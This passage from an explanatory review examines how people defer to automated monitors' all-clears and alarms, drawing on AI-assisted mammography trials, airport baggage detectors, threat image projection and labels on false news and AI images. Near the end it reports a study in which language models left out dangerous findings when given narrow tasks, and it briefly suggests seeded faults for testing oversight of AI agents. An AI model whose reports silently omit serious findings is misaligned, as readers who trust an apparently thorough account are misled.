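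Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds on scans with a safety-net warning. These times do not show how much the tag itself speeds up reading, because the AI tags the scans that look healthiest, which radiologists would read faster anyway. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times without the AI.

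The AI also assessed the scans that radiologists read without its viewer, but those radiologists did not see the results. This allows a comparison between normal scans whose tag at least one of the two radiologists could see and those whose tag neither could see.

| Scans the AI assessed as normal | Tag visible to at least one radiologist | Tag hidden from both |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
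| Sent to a conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists passed about 95% of the normal scans without a conference, whether or not they could see the tags. Those who saw a safety-net warning changed their assessment in only 48% of cases. So although radiologists followed the normal tags far more often than the warnings, there is no sign that the tags made them pass more scans.

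The cancer figures are more worrying. Radiologists who saw the tags found 20 cancers in these scans, but would have found about 36 if they had matched the rate of radiologists who did not see the tags. A shorter search could cause such a loss without noticeably changing the number of conferences, because nearly all the women who go to one are healthy. But the numbers are small, and chance would produce a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time.

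The radiologists also chose when to use the AI viewer, which lacked some tools for examining suspicious scans. If they tended to open doubtful cases in the other software, more of the cancers would have been read there regardless of the tag's effect. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for these choices in their overall results, but the counts in the table are uncorrected.

### How detection rises when people look less

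After that correction, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the other group, and recalled slightly fewer women. These results are compatible with a less careful search of the normal scans. In the formula for the team detection rate, less searching lowers only the person's detection rate for cancers the monitor does not flag, and these were a small part of the total in PRAIM.

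The safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say these would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Judging by the table, the largest loss was 16 cancers. Even if nobody had looked at the normal scans, the loss would have been about 36. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI had cleared these scans without a human reader, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls.

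These sums include only detected cancers. If the AI labelled a scan normal and the radiologist passed it after 16 seconds, a tumour on it would not appear in them until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening. PRAIM has not yet reported the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between two screenings.

A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, two radiologists read the examinations with a score of 10, and only one read the rest. A score below 10 therefore meant one fewer reader than in ordinary screening, whether or not the remaining radiologist trusted the AI.

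Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary reading, at the same specificity. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. It also reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, although radiologists did 44% less reading.

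This is much stronger evidence than PRAIM provides, because the researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and followed them for two years. Less human reading is unlikely to have caused a large overall increase in missed cancers, but a small increase remains possible. The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The totals also combine women with high and low scores, so better detection among those with high scores could hide extra misses among the others.

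Some tumours receive low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested MASAI's version of the AI on earlier mammograms. The AI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read the mammograms for the other 55%.

A second reader could not have found every interval cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and, even with hindsight, saw signs of cancer in only 31%. For the other women, searching longer would not have helped, so stopping early did no harm.

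Clinics can also hide the AI's results from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as an independent reader and could send a case to the conference by itself. The radiologists did not see its results, so an all-clear could not change their search, and the team still found the cancers that only the AI flagged. However, the radiologists could not save time on the scans the AI classified as normal.

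### Blame for disagreeing with the AI

A radiologist may also follow the AI because she expects more blame if she contradicts it and is wrong. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, after both false all-clears and false alarms, radiologists erred about six percentage points more often when they believed that the AI's result would stay on file than when they believed it would not. Only the difference for false alarms was statistically significant. Nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit, so the effect in a hospital could be larger.

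Bernstein's group then studied how people assign blame. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality, and decided as jurors would. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the description mentioned no AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

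A radiologist therefore loses far more sympathy by overriding a correct alarm than she gains by following a false all-clear. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Radiology Business, in *Medical malpractice and AI*, that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". But disagreeing with an all-clear is less risky. A radiologist who distrusts one can order another test, and if the patient is healthy, a lawsuit is unlikely. Fear of blame gives her a strong reason to act on every alarm but only a weak one to accept an all-clear, so by itself it would produce more compliance than reliance.

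Verdicts changed when participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Only a third then sided with the patient whose bleeding both the AI and the radiologist had missed. Bernstein thinks people otherwise imagine AI to be nearly perfect. But when problems are rare, even an AI that misses a large share of them has a low false omission rate, so the figure may lead jurors to excuse a radiologist for trusting it.

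The order of reading mattered to mock jurors too. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI alarm about bleeding in the brain. 75% sided with the patient when he had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in front of him, compared with 53% when he had read it first alone and then again with the AI. The participants gave individual verdicts on short written cases, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that the earlier evidence of a penalty for rejecting AI advice comes from American lay jurors. Courts that rely on appointed experts may judge differently.

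Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result would thus protect the radiologist from blame and her search from a false all-clear. But it takes longer, and clinics often buy AI to save reading time. A clinic that lets radiologists see the normal tags first, as the German programme did, keeps most of that saving but loses both protections on the scans where nothing else will prompt a second look.

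## Security screening: rare threats and automatic detection

Airport screeners spend hours looking at X-ray images of bags, nearly all of them harmless, and almost never see a real bomb. Even with no machine to advise them, people search differently when targets are this rare, in a way that looks much like deference to an all-clear.

### Searching for things that are hardly ever there

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which vision researchers call the low-prevalence effect (prevalence is the base rate of a target). In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a rough imitation of a luggage X-ray. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

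People who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) notes that low prevalence typically reduces false alarms as well as hits, which suggests a stricter cutoff. Some misses are also slips. After pressing "no target" hundreds of times, people may press it again too quickly, but they can notice and correct the mistake if given the chance.

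The effect seems to apply to each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of about 200 million trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search bags. Players gave low priority to the items that appeared least often, so a screener who regularly finds penknives may still be badly prepared to spot a bomb.

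Changing the question that searchers answer can reduce the low-prevalence effect. In the three experiments of *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, 125 adults had to pick the item most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not the target was there. This greatly reduced the effect, possibly because people had to compare the items before they could answer.

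Rarity also makes it hard to study the effect of an all-clear. Suppose that 1% of bags contain a threat, and that a detector flags 80% of those bags and 10% of the harmless ones. Only 0.2% of the unflagged bags then contain a threat, so the low-prevalence effect may be one reason an all-clear shortens the screener's search.

A screener would have passed most of the bags the detector cleared anyway. Relying on an all-clear can do harm only when the detector has missed a threat, which happens in two of every thousand bags. To collect 100 of these misses, a researcher would need 50,000 bags, plus other screeners to search the same bags without the detector. Experimenters avoid this by using far more threats than airport screeners see, which weakens the low-prevalence effect.

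### What the screener sees

*Single-view, multi-view and 3D imaging for baggage screening* (Merks and Schwaninger, 2019) describes scanners that show each cabin bag from two sides and draw coloured frames around anything that might be explosive. If the detector finds nothing, the image has no frame. With or without a frame, the screener has to search the image for prohibited items and decide whether the bag is harmless. The detector checks only for explosives, so the absence of a frame is no evidence about guns or knives.

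In some countries, when the machine raises an alarm, the screener examines the area framed on her screen and may dismiss the alarm. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss centre that studies and trains screeners, most countries automatically send every flagged bag to a second check, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosive. Screeners in those countries cannot disregard an alarm, but they can still rely too much on the absence of one.

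European rules have changed in the same direction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires staff to resolve an explosives alarm by screening the bag again with an additional method. For machines installed before July 2023 and used without software that looks for other prohibited items, a screener may still resolve the alarm herself if she can identify the object.

### True alarms that screeners dismissed

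In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 professional screeners, who could dismiss alarms on screen. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonators that make a bomb recognisable. CASRA reports results for three simulated detectors, the third of which imitates an airport that switches its detector on for only a quarter of bags.

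| Detector | Explosive threats flagged | Harmless bags flagged | PPV | Alarms after which screeners reported a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in use | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

Compliance scores that mix true and false alarms do not measure deference well. The last two columns nearly match, which could mean that screeners had learned how often to believe each detector. A screener who ignored the frames and recognised every bomb would also produce a match, because she would report a threat after every true alarm and no false one.

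With the first detector, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so they found fewer of these than the detector had flagged. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect. But screeners were more likely to accept true alarms than false ones, most of which they dismissed, so doubt about the detector can't be the whole explanation. They were judging the contents of the frame for themselves, and a lump of bare explosive often looks harmless.

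At a real checkpoint, an alarm would be even less likely to be correct. If 1% of bags contained an explosive, the first detector's PPV would be about 4%. When the PPV is below 50%, Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms, and CASRA advises sending every flagged bag to a second check. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, had also favoured automatic referral over letting screeners judge the alarms on screen.

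### Bombs that the detector missed

The best evidence on all-clears comes from Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. They hid bombs, guns and knives inside laptops and other electrical devices, and gave 98 screeners up to 15 seconds to judge each image. One group had no detector and saw the devices in separate trays. The other two groups had a detector, and one saw the devices in trays while the other saw them inside packed bags. The detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and about 10% of the harmless images. The screeners knew its hit and false-alarm rates.

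| Images on which screeners reported a threat | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, framed | 58% | 46% |
| Bomb, no frame | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless, framed | 13% | 8% |
| Harmless, no frame | 9% | 3% |

Screeners missed 60% of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues blame over-reliance on the detector, but the unaided group's results give reason to doubt this. Screeners with a detector found about 54% of all the bombs in trays but only 40% of the unflagged ones, and unaided screeners found less than 54% overall. If the unflagged bombs were as hard to see as the others, the lack of a flag lowered detection by less than 14 points, and perhaps not at all. There was no unaided group for bombs in bags, so we can't tell how much of the 82% screeners would have missed anyway.

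Other results from the trays count against over-reliance. If screeners with the detector had searched less when no frame appeared, they should have passed harmless images faster than the unaided group, but their times did not differ. They also stopped 9% of the harmless trays without a frame, while the unaided group stopped a little over half that share. Working with a detector seems to have made screeners more suspicious of everything, a spillover effect that is the opposite of reliance.

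Compliance and reliance add up to the distance between a person's cutoffs after an alarm and after an all-clear, so their sum can be calculated without a control group. The averages in the table give a sum of about 0.3 for trays and 0.6 for bags, while the formula for the best shifts gives nearly 3, including about 1.1 for reliance. Unless the frames made screeners less willing to report a bomb, screeners relied on the silences less than the detector's accuracy justified. The estimate is rough because it uses group averages and each screener saw only four unflagged bombs.

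When bombs are easier to recognise, screeners find most of those that a detector misses. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave 112 screeners a detector that flagged 75% of the bombs in ordinary bags. Three groups, which differed only in the kind of false alarm they met, found 93%, 92% and 90% of the bombs. Even if they found every flagged bomb, the groups must also have found at least 72%, 68% and 60% of the unflagged ones, respectively.

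The same calculation works for the 2020 experiment. Screeners found at least 79% of complete bombs with every detector, including one that flagged only 21%, so they must have found at least 73% of the bombs that detector missed. But the absence of an alarm from that detector was almost no evidence that a bag was safe, so screeners had little reason to rely on it.

The 2025 figures may somewhat overstate how well screeners performed. The researchers excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, some of whom may have relied on the detector most. Bombs also appeared in 12% of images, compared with about 4% in 2022, and people are better at searching for things they find often. The 2025 experiment also had no unaided group, so it shows that screeners kept searching unflagged bags, but not whether they searched them as well as they would have without the detector.

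These studies support only half of the common claim. Screeners do check alarms, and they dismiss many true ones. But the only direct comparison with unaided screeners shows little sign that screeners using automatic detection accept all-clears too readily. These experiments did not make that comparison for packed bags, where the most bombs got through.

### Guns, knives and misplaced alarms

In the 2022 experiment, screeners with the detector found guns and knives about as well as those without it, although the detector looked only for explosives and images with these weapons never had frames. The screeners therefore did not treat a bag without a frame as safe in every respect.

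In the 2025 experiment, false alarms on harmless items led people to miss threats elsewhere in the bag. One group saw these false alarms only on bags without a threat, so no bag with a knife had a frame. The other two groups saw some or all of them on bags that also contained a gun or knife, and their miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher. The increase was smaller for guns, which are easier to recognise.

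Huegli and colleagues suggest that a misplaced frame can stop a screener from searching the rest of the image. They cite a luggage-search study by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, in which students missed most of the knives when the frame was in the wrong place. Professionals with colour images did much better. The comparison between groups shows that an alarm caused the extra misses. If only outcomes were counted, each missed knife would look like an omission error, caused by the detector's failure to mark knives. The same ambiguity arises in mammography, where unmarked tumours often share an image with marks elsewhere.

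### False-alarm-prone and miss-prone monitors in the laboratory

*Effects of response bias and judgment framing* (Rice and McCarley, 2011) compared a detector whose errors were mainly misses with an equally accurate one whose errors were mainly false alarms. The experiments with professionals did not include this comparison. Students searched simulated luggage X-rays and received text messages giving the detector's verdict and, after each answer, feedback, so misses were as easy to notice as false alarms. False alarms still harmed the students' performance more and made them use the detector less.

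So unnoticed misses don't fully explain why false alarms have the greater effect, though they might for a pilot. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cautions that most experiments of this kind used difficult searches. When Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson compared errors that people could easily see, misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust.

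People who often see a detector miss targets can stay wary when it raises no alarm. In Wiczorek and Meyer's digit search, students whose "no target" cues were right only 60% of the time took more second looks after those cues than after "target" cues. Airport screeners, however, would almost never see a miss unless airports staged one.

### Threat image projection

Airports create fictional threats for screeners to find. Threat image projection merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to judge it like any other image, and the machine then displays a message that the threat was fictional. According to CASRA, projection raises the share of images with a prohibited item from almost nothing to between 2% and 4%. Officials also send people through checkpoints with simulated explosives. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Aviation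 security screening approved equipment list* covers the libraries of threat images, which the department defines and controls.

A projected threat is a seeded fault, and seeded faults could also test the oversight of AI agents. The airport knows where every fictional threat is, so it can calculate what share each screener finds. Real threats are too rare for this. Even with projected threats, the estimate takes time. If 2% of images contain one, a screener has to judge about 5,000 images to see 100 threats, and if she detects 80% of them, the margin of error is still about eight percentage points either way.

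The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a four-month field study by Buser and colleagues. Screeners found a smaller share of threats the longer they spent on task, and the share fell faster when their workload was high.

Projection should also make screeners search better, since it makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback on their misses. The improvement is probably limited. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 16% of tools at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1%, so much of the low-prevalence effect would remain at a rate of 2% to 4%.

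Laboratory searches with inserted targets have produced similar results. People looking for a rare letter T among Ls missed fewer when the researchers added trials with known targets and gave feedback after each answer. When there were two rare targets, T and O, people improved more on a letter the more often it appeared in the added trials. This suggests that projecting images of guns will do little to help airport screeners detect bombs, and that no image library will prepare them well for a weapon unlike anything in it. Real bombs are so rare that it is difficult to establish directly whether projection helps screeners find more of them. Covert tests with objects missing from the library would come closest to measuring this.

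Projection could also settle the question the 2022 experiment left open. An airport could insert the same fictional bombs with a frame, without a frame, and on shifts when the detector was off. Comparing the last two conditions would measure reliance among working screeners, at a base rate much closer to the real one and without waiting for the detector to miss anything.

### Bags that no person looks at

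Some all-clears now end the human search. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 23* (2020) describes hold-baggage screeners as mainly judging objects that have already set off an alarm. For cabin bags, the 2023 European regulation requires a screener to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. If the machine can also detect explosives, software that looks for other prohibited items may analyse the image in the screener's place. A bag that sets off neither the explosives alarm nor the software's alarm can then pass without anyone viewing its image. An earlier text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) had a chapter on "auto clear software" where the rules for this software now appear.

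Such products are on the market. Bielby (2026) reports that software from Smiths Detection met the European standard for "alarm-only screening" and that the Netherlands and Germany had already approved it. In alarm-only screening, staff skip the routine review of images and attend only to bags that need intervention. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) also lists software from SeeTrue that met the standard on scanners from several makers. According to ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process of security equipment*, its tests do not amount to approval, which is up to each country.

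How much this reduces detection depends on the threats. In the 2025 experiment, a checkpoint that searched every flagged bag and looked at no others could have found at most 75% of the bombs, whereas the screeners found 90% or more. In the 2022 experiment, where bombs were hidden in devices inside packed bags, screeners found only 39%. Searching every flagged bag by hand could have found up to 75%, and viewing the unflagged images added less than five percentage points. For those bombs, letting people dismiss alarms reduced detection far more than no longer having them view unflagged bags would have. A checkpoint could avoid both losses by searching every flagged bag and still having someone view the rest, as Huegli and colleagues recommend.

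Alarm-only screening also changes which bags screeners practise on. If 1% of bags contained a prohibited item, and the software flagged 90% of those and 5% of the rest, about 15% of the bags screeners saw would contain one. The low-prevalence effect should be weaker for those bags. But screeners would get no practice at finding items the software misses, and a fictional threat projected into an unflagged bag would test only the software.

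## Silence compared with an explicit all-clear message

An all-clear can be silent, as when an airport screening system draws no frame on the image, or explicit, such as the label "Normal" in the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. Silence from one monitor and a message from an equally accurate one carry the same information if the person knows the monitor checked the case. People may still respond to them differently, because silence is easy to overlook and can have causes other than a clean result.

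### "Cancer Absent" or no message

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared silence with an explicit all-clear message in four experiments with 152 non-expert observers. Participants first had to judge at least 14 of 20 training images correctly. Each then searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had pasted into a healthy scan. They had no time limit for each image and got no feedback on their answers.

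Patterson and Kunar showed the monitor's result as text beside the image. In two of their experiments, a message appeared only with an alarm, and in the other two, every image had one. They also varied how definite the wording was.

| Experiment | People | Alarm | All-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | No message |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
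| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

In all four, the monitor flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so it was right on 67% of trials. Because cancers were rare, only 18% of its alarms were right (20 of 110), compared with 95% of its all-clears (180 of 190). The two signals were still equally informative, because an alarm doubled the odds of cancer and an all-clear halved them. Each should therefore have moved a good decision maker's cutoff by the same amount. The participants knew that the monitor was sometimes wrong, but not how often.

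People missed more cancers when every image came with either an alarm or an all-clear than when only alarms were shown. The gap between their miss rates for unflagged and flagged cancers was also wider. Together, these results mean that people missed more of the unflagged cancers after an explicit all-clear than after silence. The share of healthy images in which they reported a cancer did not differ between the two conditions.

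The explicit all-clears reduced cancer detections and brought no measurable benefit. This is slightly odd, because Patterson and Kunar found that people were less willing to report cancer on unflagged images when every image had a message, and that stricter cutoff should also have reduced false alarms. People probably reported few cancers on healthy unflagged images to begin with, so a small reduction could have gone unnoticed.

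Since silence and "Cancer Absent" were right equally often, the difference must come from how people interpreted them. Some people who saw no message may not have treated its absence as a verdict. Patterson and Kunar had predicted that people would search more thoroughly without an explicit recommendation.

Experiment 2 complicates the result because people in it missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, the reverse of what deference to the monitor would produce. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this. They considered whether the words "Cancer Likely" had led people to second-guess the alarms, but the same words had no such effect in Experiment 4, which used the same images. Experiment 2 supplied half of the data on silence, so it accounts for some of the difference between silence and messages. Comparing only Experiments 1 and 3, which used the same alarm, also favours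 silence, since people in Experiment 1 missed the fewest cancers overall and raised no more false alarms than the other groups.

The experiments can compare silence with a message, but they can't compare either with unaided search because nobody searched the images without a monitor. Compared with unaided search, silence may have had no effect, or even made people search harder. Patterson and Kunar say future work should add a baseline without messages. They use "over-reliance" for the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers, and the alarms also contribute to that gap.

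The definite wording widened the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers, so people deferred more to "Cancer Present" than to "Cancer Likely". Hedging the message reduced deference, but it also made people worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Patterson and Kunar recommend that clinics test the version from Experiment 1, which used definite alarms and no other messages. Radiologists may respond differently from students, and far fewer than one in ten of the cases they see are cancers.

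An explicit all-clear can also change who looks at a case. Patterson and Kunar object to a proposal by Goldenberg and Peled that experienced readers should verify positive results and less experienced staff could handle negative ones. They argue that less experienced staff may depend more on the monitor, so the cancers it missed would go to the people least likely to find them.

### Whether a wrong message does more harm than a wrong silence

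People may lose more trust in a monitor that gives a wrong answer than in one that gives none. In the luggage searches described earlier, Rice and McCarley found that false alarms harmed students' performance more than misses did, even though the monitor gave both verdicts as text. In a second experiment, they framed the false alarms as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements, and the gap shrank. Part of the harm from a false alarm therefore seems to come from the monitor explicitly giving a wrong answer.

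If the same is true of all-clears, a "clear" message that proves wrong should damage trust more than a silence that proves wrong. People would then defer more to explicit all-clears at first but lose trust in them sooner. Rice and McCarley varied the framing of false alarms but not of misses, so their experiment did not test this. Patterson and Kunar's study could not have shown it either, because participants never found out which all-clears were wrong.

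People can still respond differently to alarms and all-clears when both are equally explicit. In the digit search by Wiczorek, Meyer and Günzler, every all-clear had its own green cue, and inaccurate alarms still removed reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer also gave some students neutral labels, "tissue A" and "tissue B" in two shades of blue, instead of "target" and "no target" in red and green. When the two signals were equally accurate, these students still took more second looks after the label that meant there was no 3. The colour green and the word "no" cannot explain this, but it might have happened because the students had not found a 3 themselves.

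The asymmetry that Rice and McCarley reduced may not be reliable. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate it in another simulated baggage search. People reported targets faster with a monitor prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but the study found no general difference between the effects of the two errors on accuracy or response time. Framing may matter, but the evidence from false alarms is limited.

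### Headlines without a warning

Alarms on some cases can change how people interpret silence on the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with warnings on false news. If fact-checkers label some false headlines, readers may assume that they checked the others and found them true. This makes the unlabelled headlines more believable, including false ones that nobody has checked.

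In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered ratings of tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised ratings of untagged headlines by 0.011. With so many participants, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is tiny. The tag was also easy to overlook.

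The second study asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw them without stamps. The second group saw a red "FALSE" stamp across the pictures of 12 of the false headlines. The third group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the true headlines.

| Headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
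|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | none shown | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | none shown | none shown | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines, more so for false ones (6.4 points) than for true ones (3.6). Overall, the lack of a stamp encouraged sharing about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the third group. In the mammogram experiments, by contrast, an explicit all-clear had more effect than silence.

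Adding "TRUE" stamps reversed the effect on unstamped headlines. People could now tell that nobody had checked an unstamped headline, and they shared it slightly less than people who saw no stamps at all. Asked afterwards, 38% of people who saw only "FALSE" stamps thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16% of those who saw both kinds.

Participants were partly justified in taking a missing stamp as a sign that a headline was true. Half of all the headlines were true, but when only false ones were stamped, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines (80%) were true. When true headlines were stamped too, four of the eight unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp was no evidence either way. Pennycook and colleagues use a Bayesian model to show that a rational reader should trust unstamped headlines more in the first case but not in the second. Participants had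 the information to reason this way, because the instructions explained the stamps and gave the share of headlines that fact-checkers had examined (75%).

Even a justified inference from a missing warning can do harm if fact-checkers reach few of the false headlines. In the second study, a "FALSE" stamp cut sharing of a false headline by 13.7 points, and the absence of a stamp raised it by 6.4 points. At those rates, warnings increase total sharing of false headlines if fewer than about a third of them get one. The true threshold may be lower, because Pennycook and colleagues expect the effect of a missing stamp to weaken when people believe most headlines are unchecked. That is probably the usual situation on social media, where writing a false story takes much less time than checking it.

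These results concern what people are willing to believe and share, not how carefully they search. The participants could judge only the headline, whereas a radiologist can spend longer searching an unmarked scan. The sharing decisions were also hypothetical.

### Images without an AI label

Labels on AI-made images raise the same problem, because platforms will not catch every image. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Each person saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images made or altered by AI, and judged whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

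Either label lowered belief in the image it was attached to by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels on some images raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much. As with the headlines, some increase was reasonable, since six of the nine unlabelled images were real, compared with half of the images in the group that saw no labels.

The harmful part of the effect is less certain. Belief in unlabelled real photographs rose by 0.024, but belief in unlabelled AI images rose by only 0.011, which could have been due to chance. The difference between the two increases could also have been due to chance, so the study does not establish whether labels make people trust unlabelled fakes more.

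*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in all, in which labelling only some content again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also lowered belief in posts whose claims were true. People seem to have taken the label as a judgement on the claim, which it did not cover, since an artificial image can still illustrate a true claim.

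People can also mistake a missing label for evidence that a claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) had 1,354 people judge true and false claims shown with AI-generated or human-made images. Labeling the AI images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, but more likely to believe false claims shown with the unlabeled human-made images. Those images were correctly left unlabeled because AI had not made them, but this was not evidence about the claims.

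Airport screeners did not make this mistake about guns and knives in the 2022 experiment with hidden bombs. They know from their work what an explosives detector is designed to detect, whereas a social media user may never have considered what an AI label covers.

### What silence can mean

A monitor may be silent because it checked the case and found nothing, never checked the case, was not set to look for the problem that occurred, or was off. A monitor that found nothing may have missed a problem. An explicit all-clear message lets people tell some of these situations apart.

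| What happened | Monitor that only raises alarms | Monitor that also displays "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the case, which was harmless | Silence | "Clear" |
| Checked the case and missed a problem | Silence | "Clear" |
| Checked only for other kinds of problem | Silence | "Clear" |
| Did not check this case | Silence | No message |
| Was off | Silence | No message |

A "clear" message is therefore evidence that the monitor was working and examined the case. The pilots at Detroit had no such evidence about their take-off warning. But a monitor that misses a problem sends the same "clear" message, and users can't tell that a check was narrow unless the message lists what the monitor looked for.

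Some monitors are also silent when their results are inconclusive. The AI in the German breast-screening study gave about 40% of scans neither a "normal" tag nor a safety-net warning. A radiologist who knew the system could take the missing tag as a reason to look carefully, whereas silence from a monitor that only raises alarms suggests that nothing is wrong.

Monitors built on AI models can be silent about dangers they are able to recognise. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lump in the lung, called a nodule, and an unrelated, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest. When told to report all significant findings, the models almost always mentioned the dangerous one. When told to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8% to 53% of cases, depending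 on the model. When told to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned it.

In the last result, the model simply did what it was told, and one could say the same of the others. Shin replies that people also overlook things because a task tells them what to attend to. The cause makes little difference to someone reading the output, since a thorough account of a nodule looks the same whether or not the model left something out. The effect varied widely in size across the seven models Shin tested, and one reported dangers reliably despite the narrow task. A separate check with an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding in 24 of the cases.

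### When the message is worth its cost

The value of a "clear" message depends on how often the monitor fails to check. The breast-screening software in the earlier example has 85% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. Suppose it receives 10,000 scans, 60 of which show cancer, and fails to process 2,000 of them, including 12 that show cancer. It misses another seven cancers among the scans it does process. If it only raises alarms, the radiologist has 9,164 unmarked scans, 19 of which show cancer, and cannot tell which ones the software skipped.

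If every processed scan without an alarm carries a "clear" message, she can see that 2,000 scans have neither a mark nor a message. These make up 22% of the unmarked scans but contain nearly two-thirds of the cancers on unmarked scans. Each has a 0.6% risk of cancer, compared with 0.1% for a scan with the message.

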